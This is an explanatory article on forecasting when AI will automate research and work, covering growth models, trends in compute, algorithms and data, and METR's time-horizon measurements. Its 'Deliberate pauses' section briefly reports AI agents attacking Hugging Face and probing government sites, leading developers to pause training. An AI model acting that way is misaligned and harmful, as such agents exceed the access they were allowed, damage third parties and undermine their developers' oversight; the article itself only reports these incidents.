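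Automating a task takes both an AI capable of doing it and enough compute to run that AI. GATE calculates a number of "digital workers" by dividing the compute available for running AI by the compute needed to match one worker's output. The compute needed per worker rises by nine orders of magnitude from the easiest task to the hardest. On GATE's default figures, one Nvidia H100, the chip it uses as a benchmark, could replace 30 million people at the easiest task, while replacing one person at the hardest would take about 33 H100s.

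Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even under conservative settings, the world in the model has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. Economic growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the historical 3% a year. According to AI Futures Project, GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034 under its middle settings.

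*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) examines the default run, in which the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely to be right. They then add three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't move to new tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks.

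The most doubtful assumption is the planner, which knows exactly how much compute full automation needs and spends accordingly.

Real investors lack the knowledge that the model's planner has. Potlogea and Ho added investor doubt and benefits that investors can't capture, but the planner still put about 15% of world output into AI in the first year. They couldn't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower.

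Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It also warns that some odd results may come from the solver failing to find the best plan. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI says the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data before its predictions are realistic.

GATE also leaves out the most direct form of the loop, in which AI does the research itself. In the model, AI raises output, and output pays for research. Potlogea and Ho point out that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000%. The model can't represent a data centre full of AI researchers improving their own software while the economy outside stays much the same.

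### Coding first, then judgement

That scenario is the main subject of the AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It follows one leading AI company and leaves the wider economy out. In outline:

research effort = research taste × experiments run

Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Research effort then improves software, under the usual assumption that further improvements take more effort as ideas get harder to find.

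The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC). To estimate when the AC will arrive, the model extends the trend in the time horizon of AI agents on coding tasks until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks would be enough for an AC. The trend slows if compute or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI takes over coding. By default, it also speeds up independently of these factors. The argument for this is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so doublings must eventually get easier.

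In the second stage, AI acquires research taste until it reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Better taste can still speed up research, because it gets more out of each experiment.

What happens after that depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure). If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, they take 6, 4.2 and 2.9 months, and infinitely many would fit into 20 months, so progress keeps accelerating until it meets some physical limit. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress slows down. Using the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the middle estimate of this ratio was 1.2 when only taste improves.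 The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. Growing compute shifts all of these results towards faster progress.

At release, Lifland's settings put the median for an Automated Coder in late 2030, and Kokotajlo's put it in 2029. The weakest assumption is that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. When Kokotajlo assumed steady exponential growth instead and kept his other inputs the same, his median moved five years later, to 2034.

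### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and far too sensitive to that bend, which by his account could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, his research note of February 2026, drops the time horizon altogether. It has 8 parameters where the larger model has 33, and two equations:

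growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × (log(C × S) − log E)

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. Dividing L by 1 − f reflects Amdahl's law, as people move to the tasks AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from labour and compute respectively, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The second equation is an S-shaped curve that turns effective compute, C × S, into f, the share of tasks automated. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily better AI leads to more automation.

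Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing 5x a year. He also assumed that compute grows 2.6x a year and the research staff doubles each year until 2029, after which both slow down. At the middle of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about two million times more effective compute. At its initial growth rate of 13x a year, effective compute would reach that level by autumn 2031. Solving the equations year by year gives early 2033, because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029 and new ideas get harder to find. Kwa's own median, over many random draws, is mid-2032 in one passage of the note and late 2032 in another.

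The inputs are the most doubtful part of the model. Kwa calls them educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around, and says the whole exercise took about 15 hours. The model therefore agrees with the AI Futures Model partly because the people behind the two consulted each other. Kwa also doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, since AI did so little research before 2025.

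### What moves the date

METR's equations are simple enough that a reader can change one assumption at a time. The table starts with each assumption at the middle of its range and gives approximate dates for when 99% of AI research would be automated.

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | early 2033 |
| Automated tasks can partly substitute for human ones | autumn 2032 |
| Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.3) | early 2030 |
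| Ideas get harder quickly (β = 1) | mid-2035 |
| Better AI becomes automation easily (1/v = 1.5) | end of 2028 |
| Better AI becomes automation with difficulty (1/v = 4.2) | early 2038 |
| AI helps research no more than it did in January 2026 | autumn 2033 |
| Compute stops growing in 2029 | 2070s |

**Substitution.** Amdahl's law assumes that more of one task can never make up for less of another. In practice a team short of good ideas can run more cheap experiments instead. The other three models allow for some of this with a parameter, ρ, which turns Amdahl's speed-up into (1 ÷ (1 − f)) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. The AI Futures Model sets ρ to −2 for coding, and GATE uses −0.65 for the whole economy. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly, the speed-ups would be:

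| Share automated | No substitution | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 345 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | about 119,000 |

Switching METR's model to ρ = −2 brings its date forward by only about four months, because labour is the smaller of the two inputs to research.

**Compute for experiments.** At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so when 99% automation multiplies effective labour by 100, research output at fixed compute rises only by a factor of 2.6. This is why removing AI's growing contribution delays the date by nine months, while freezing compute in 2029 delays it by more than forty years. Although METR's model is about AI speeding up its own development, most of the progress in it comes from chips, on the assumption that people will keep buying them.

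Davidson's feedback loop is much stronger than Kwa's, partly because Davidson's AI also helps produce better chips and larger budgets, whereas Kwa fixes the growth of compute in advance. The AI Futures Model limits the contribution of labour a little more than METR's model does, because it caps what an unlimited number of researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The same team's earlier model, used for *AI 2027*, left out experiment compute as an input. When the team first included it, their forecast for an older coding milestone became about a year later.

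**Harder ideas.** Varying β across Kwa's range moves METR's date by more than five years. The value of β also determines whether AI research could take off without new chips, because that requires α to be larger than β. This happens only in a small part of his ranges, where α is near 0.35 and β near 0.3. GATE's figures for labour, 0.4 against 0.32, do meet this condition, because they ignore the chips that experiments need. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* left out diminishing returns by accident. Correcting that, and assuming smaller speed-ups from AI before it can do all the coding, made the forecast for the same milestone about two years later.

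Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His results don't support that much confidence. He says a later date would require both a high β and slow automation, but he also finds that slow automation alone is enough when 1/v exceeds 3.6, and the values of 1/v he considers go up to 4.2.

In METR's model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa reasons that each unit of progress removes a constant fraction of the work people still do. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 700-fold increase in effective compute, or roughly four more years at the pace of the early 2030s.

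The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of curve for coding but gives it a ceiling of 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite point, where a curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at about 95%. If METR's curve had the higher ceiling, AI would finish automating research around mid-2030, more than two years before the unaltered model reaches 99%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The higher ceiling reflects the real possibility that AI above some level of ability could do every task without people, but no measurement yet shows where that level is.

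## How fast compute, algorithms and data have grown, and whether they can keep growing

The growth models depend heavily on developers being able to keep adding computing power, which is also the input researchers measure best. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, and they have no agreed measure for data.

### Training compute

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the developer used. As of 5 November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds growth of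 4.4x a year since 2010.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5x a year, and since 2023 AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, those rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year.

Developers have also made training runs about 1.4x longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4).

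These figures describe the years up to early 2025 better than the period since, because companies reveal little about their newest models. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. There is no public estimate of the training compute for the frontier models of 2026.

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 was an attempt to make progress with a much larger model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that many people found it disappointing. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI instead built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the older GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training.

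Progress didn't slow down. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. One possible reason is that the final training run is only part of a company's computing, and the total kept growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total, which includes experiments and serving customers, grew about 4x a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But compute can't be the whole explanation, because METR found that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

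### Why estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3x to 60x

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers have to compare models from different years. They often don't know how much compute each model took to train, and few tests are both easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance target chosen. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7x a year, which Cotra mistakenly lowered, was based on matching a 2012 image classifier, where there may have been few further savings to find. For language models, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated about 3x a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text.

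Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained several sizes of each generation of its Llama models with the same methods, so comparing the sizes gives an estimate of k, which averages 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed to use e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Statistical error widens the range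 to between 1 and 50.

The figure of 60x comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took twelve scores that models had already reached on an index of benchmarks and measured how fast the least compute needed to match each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of the twelve rates is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. The rates range from 2x to 30,000x and don't rise steadily from easy scores to hard ones, so the difficulty of the target can't explain all the disagreement between studies.

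Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the output of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. The company with the best model has nothing better to copy, so a forecast of the frontier shouldn't use the rate at which other developers catch up.

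A commenter on Scher's article suspected that two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were producing the high figures. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Scher himself expected 20x rather than 60x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The table also includes an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

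| Estimate | What the models had to match | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | A 2012 image classifier | 1.7x | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Accuracy in predicting text | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task an agent can complete | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
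| Scher | A benchmark score someone had already reached | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x |

Similar numbers in such a table don't necessarily support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published figures of 3x to 4x a year measure different things, and that one of them measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

### Gains that depend on scale

Forecasters usually treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs and multiply them. That would be a mistake if the best algorithms only improve results when used with a lot of compute.

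The estimate of 3x a year implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible by removing improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x each, and all of them together reduced it by less than 10x.

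The advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over the LSTM, which it replaced, grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to 2023 levels of compute and attribute a 352x gain to the switch. They attribute a further 3.7x to a better balance between model size and training text, and 2.6x to everything else.

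The total is about 3,360x. The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms comes from a few old ones whose benefits grow as developers buy more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% a year from its algorithms when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over a standard transformer, with no annual gain.

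The evidence for this is thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure comes from extending their trend by about five orders of magnitude. The result also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Still, the experiments make it risky to assume that algorithms would keep improving at 3x or 6x a year if compute stopped growing.

The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, when training after the initial text-prediction stage is included. Its author says this estimate might change from one day to the next. For frontier models, any rate from 3x to 10x a year seems defensible.

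### Data

Much algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this, and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on combinations of published training methods and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest method to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times as much.

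Multiplying those figures would give 44x, but the newest method and text together improved efficiency by only about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year). Even so, Patel and Han found that better text and better methods help almost independently of each other, since adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. They also warn that careful text selection probably matters more for small models, which can absorb less, and that many improvements in method were valuable because they made huge training runs possible.

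Selecting better text uses up a limited stock. Epoch AI has estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality human text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. If compute grows 5x each year, training most efficiently requires about 2.2x more text each year. A developer who trains on 30 trillion tokens today (an invented figure) would then need 300 trillion in less than three years. In practice, developers use more text per parameter than is most efficient for training, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

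Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, could extend the supply of training data. It clearly helps a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, but it is less clear whether it can also improve the best model. Patel and Han call this a crucial question but didn't test it.

Developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result, such as a broken program and the tests it should pass once fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Code is easy to score automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a claims handler made the right decision on a disputed insurance claim.

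The need for such records could make data the limiting input for automating ordinary jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

The forecasting models barely account for data. Davidson leaves it out, AI Futures Project ties it to algorithms, and METR's two equations have no term for it. But data still enters indirectly, because the measured rates of algorithmic progress include past improvements in data. Extending those rates therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that developers will keep finding better data as fast as they have so far. Lifland, of AI Futures Project, guesses that modelling data properly would make his forecast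 a little later.

### Money, power and chips up to 2030

Epoch AI expects world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The large cloud companies have increased their spending by about 70% a year, and it takes up most of their operating profits. Because chip performance per dollar also grows 1.49x a year, the computing power they can buy grows about 2.5x a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

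The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, so their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry as a whole.

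Sustaining growth of 4x a year at that point would require spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Electricity and construction limit growth over shorter periods. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so by the end of 2026 developers must have started building most of the large sites they want for late 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million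 by January 2028, which means the largest single site would grow by little more than 2x a year. Developers who want 5x a year will have to spread training runs over several sites or use their chips better.

The supply of AI chips is already tight, and the hourly price of renting one rose about 30% in early 2026. AI chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make. The sales figures count finished chips, so they reflect any memory shortage to date, but they can't show how quickly memory makers will expand.

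Growth near today's pace looks plausible for another two or three years. After that, a slowdown towards 2.5x a year or less seems more likely than not, unless AI revenue grows enough to pay for much larger purchases. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that current trends appear set to continue through 2030, but this is hard to reconcile with the spending it would require.

### What a compute slowdown would do to the dates

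Whitfill and colleagues worked out what such a slowdown would mean for the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same steady rate, then after a while:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The elasticity γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The returns to experiments are λ, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are exponential rates, so half of 4x a year is 2x.)

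OpenAI's compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from about 2019 to 2025, as the formula predicts if γ is constant. But the two could have risen together for many other reasons, so Whitfill and colleagues looked for a more direct test. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family of models that share the same methods, and the slope should be the same for every family.

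Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they allowed for models trained on more or less text than in the efficient recipe. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. The test also relied partly on horizons inferred from other benchmarks, and they don't consider it decisive.

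The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the trend line is real, the delays grow, and an AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts instead of two.

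The paper's crucial assumption is that compute limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out AI researchers improving software quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. But the paper offers no evidence about the effect of suddenly adding millions of capable AI researchers.

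The table shows how the assumption affects the basic division, using a hypothetical gap of six orders of magnitude and a fall in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

| Algorithmic progress today | Compute grows 5x | Compute grows 2.5x, algorithms unaffected | Compute grows 2.5x, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
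| 3x a year | 5.1 years | 6.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 6x a year | 4.1 years | 5.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 10x a year | 3.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays AI that could do a large share of human work by about two to three times as many years if algorithmic progress slows too. Forecasters who expect such AI before 2029 can mostly ignore this, because the chips for those years are already in use, on order or under construction. But the slowdown could easily add several years to forecasts with a median in the 2030s.

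### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused again and would resume only once confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

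A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast measured in years. Even if all progress stopped for two weeks, the forecast date would move by only two weeks, and in practice data centre construction and training at rival companies continue. A halt that governments imposed on the whole industry for a year or more would affect the forecast more, especially if investors responded by cancelling chip orders.

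The AI Futures Project's current forecasts leave out both kinds of pause, so readers who want to know when AI will actually arrive have to add their own estimate of the delay. For example, someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a two-year halt before the forecast date would add eight months, a third of two years. Scoring these forecasts later will require a record of how long the pauses lasted, because a few weeks lost in 2026 couldn't explain a two-year error.

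## Extrapolating the length of task that AI agents can complete

A forecaster who extrapolates compute and algorithms still has to guess what AI will be able to do with them. Extrapolating AI's measured performance avoids that guess. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, look at the results and try again.

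### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

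METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times these people took when they succeeded, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure.

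For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% at about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the agents Kwa and colleagues tested.

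Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, though the name misleads people into thinking it is how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Their success also varies among tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new results, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

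### The series so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table combines those results with METR's older estimate for GPT-2 and its later estimates for models released in 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
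| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too high to measure reliably |

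When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for two results from the new tasks: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

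The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line. In METR's January data, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure comes from only a few models, and METR gave no error range for it.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original 170 tasks, it was 165 days since 2023. New and corrected tasks shortened it by a fifth, although METR measured mostly the same models. The revision lowered the estimated task length for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the estimated growth between them faster.

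Some of the apparent acceleration might come from measuring task difficulty by human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required much more progress.

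Leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a line that starts there will look too steep. But that can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached eight times that within a year, which is three doublings at just under four months each, all above 30 minutes.

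### From 16 hours to a working month

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. An increase from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. That is 13.5 months at four months per doubling, or about 24 months at seven. Counting from the spring of 2026, AI agents would complete half of month-long tasks like METR's between mid-2027 and the spring of 2028.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
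|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 22 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7x | 15 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 10 months |
| November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 10x | 12 months |

Starting from the November figure gives a similar date. If GPT-6 Astra could do 40-hour tasks when OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, 2.1 doublings remain, which would take about seven months at the latest rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach the same milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

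Even a large error in the measured horizons shifts this sort of forecast only modestly if every horizon is off by the same factor. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, the true ones would be 3.3 doublings behind, or 13 months at the faster pace. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope of the line than in any single point on it, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers every model's horizon together. An error that grows with the length of the task affects the forecast more because it changes the slope. Slower growth in computing power would also change the slope, and these dates assume that growth won't slow.

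### Why a month-long horizon doesn't automate a job

Neither date is a forecast of when AI will be able to take over somebody's job. The people METR timed had never seen the material, so they needed much longer than someone who works with it every day. Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

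At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor a month takes an insider between 9 and 33 hours. The length of task that agents can complete would have to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times to reach a month of an insider's work, which adds 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling.

Most jobs aren't a single long task. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be split among 1,000 people. Similarly, a claims handler who spends 20 minutes on each routine claim never does anything that requires a one-month horizon. By that measure, AI might have been ready for her job in 2025. The main obstacles were that it had no access to the old policy database and no way of knowing when to telephone the garage, and getting better at writing code for trading software will fix neither.

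When METR's first results appeared, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers had taken them as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. The article argued that the study provided little evidence about this, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts, but the complaint is still valid.

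Other kinds of work may be far behind software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A type of work with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's would be 6.6 doublings behind, or 27 months if both horizons double every four months.

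That proviso is doubtful for work that is hard to score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which gives some support to extrapolation, but a computer could score even the messier tasks.

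METR's November update added work that requires judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the gap, since developers can use it most easily where software can check the answer. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so a forecast of automated AI research must account for these failures.

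### Problems with the measurements

Estimates of the time horizon are least certain for the longest tasks, where forecasters start extrapolating. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January collection were listed as taking people eight hours or more. METR had timed people completing only five of these and used estimates for the other 26. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, because a single attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a professional's pay.

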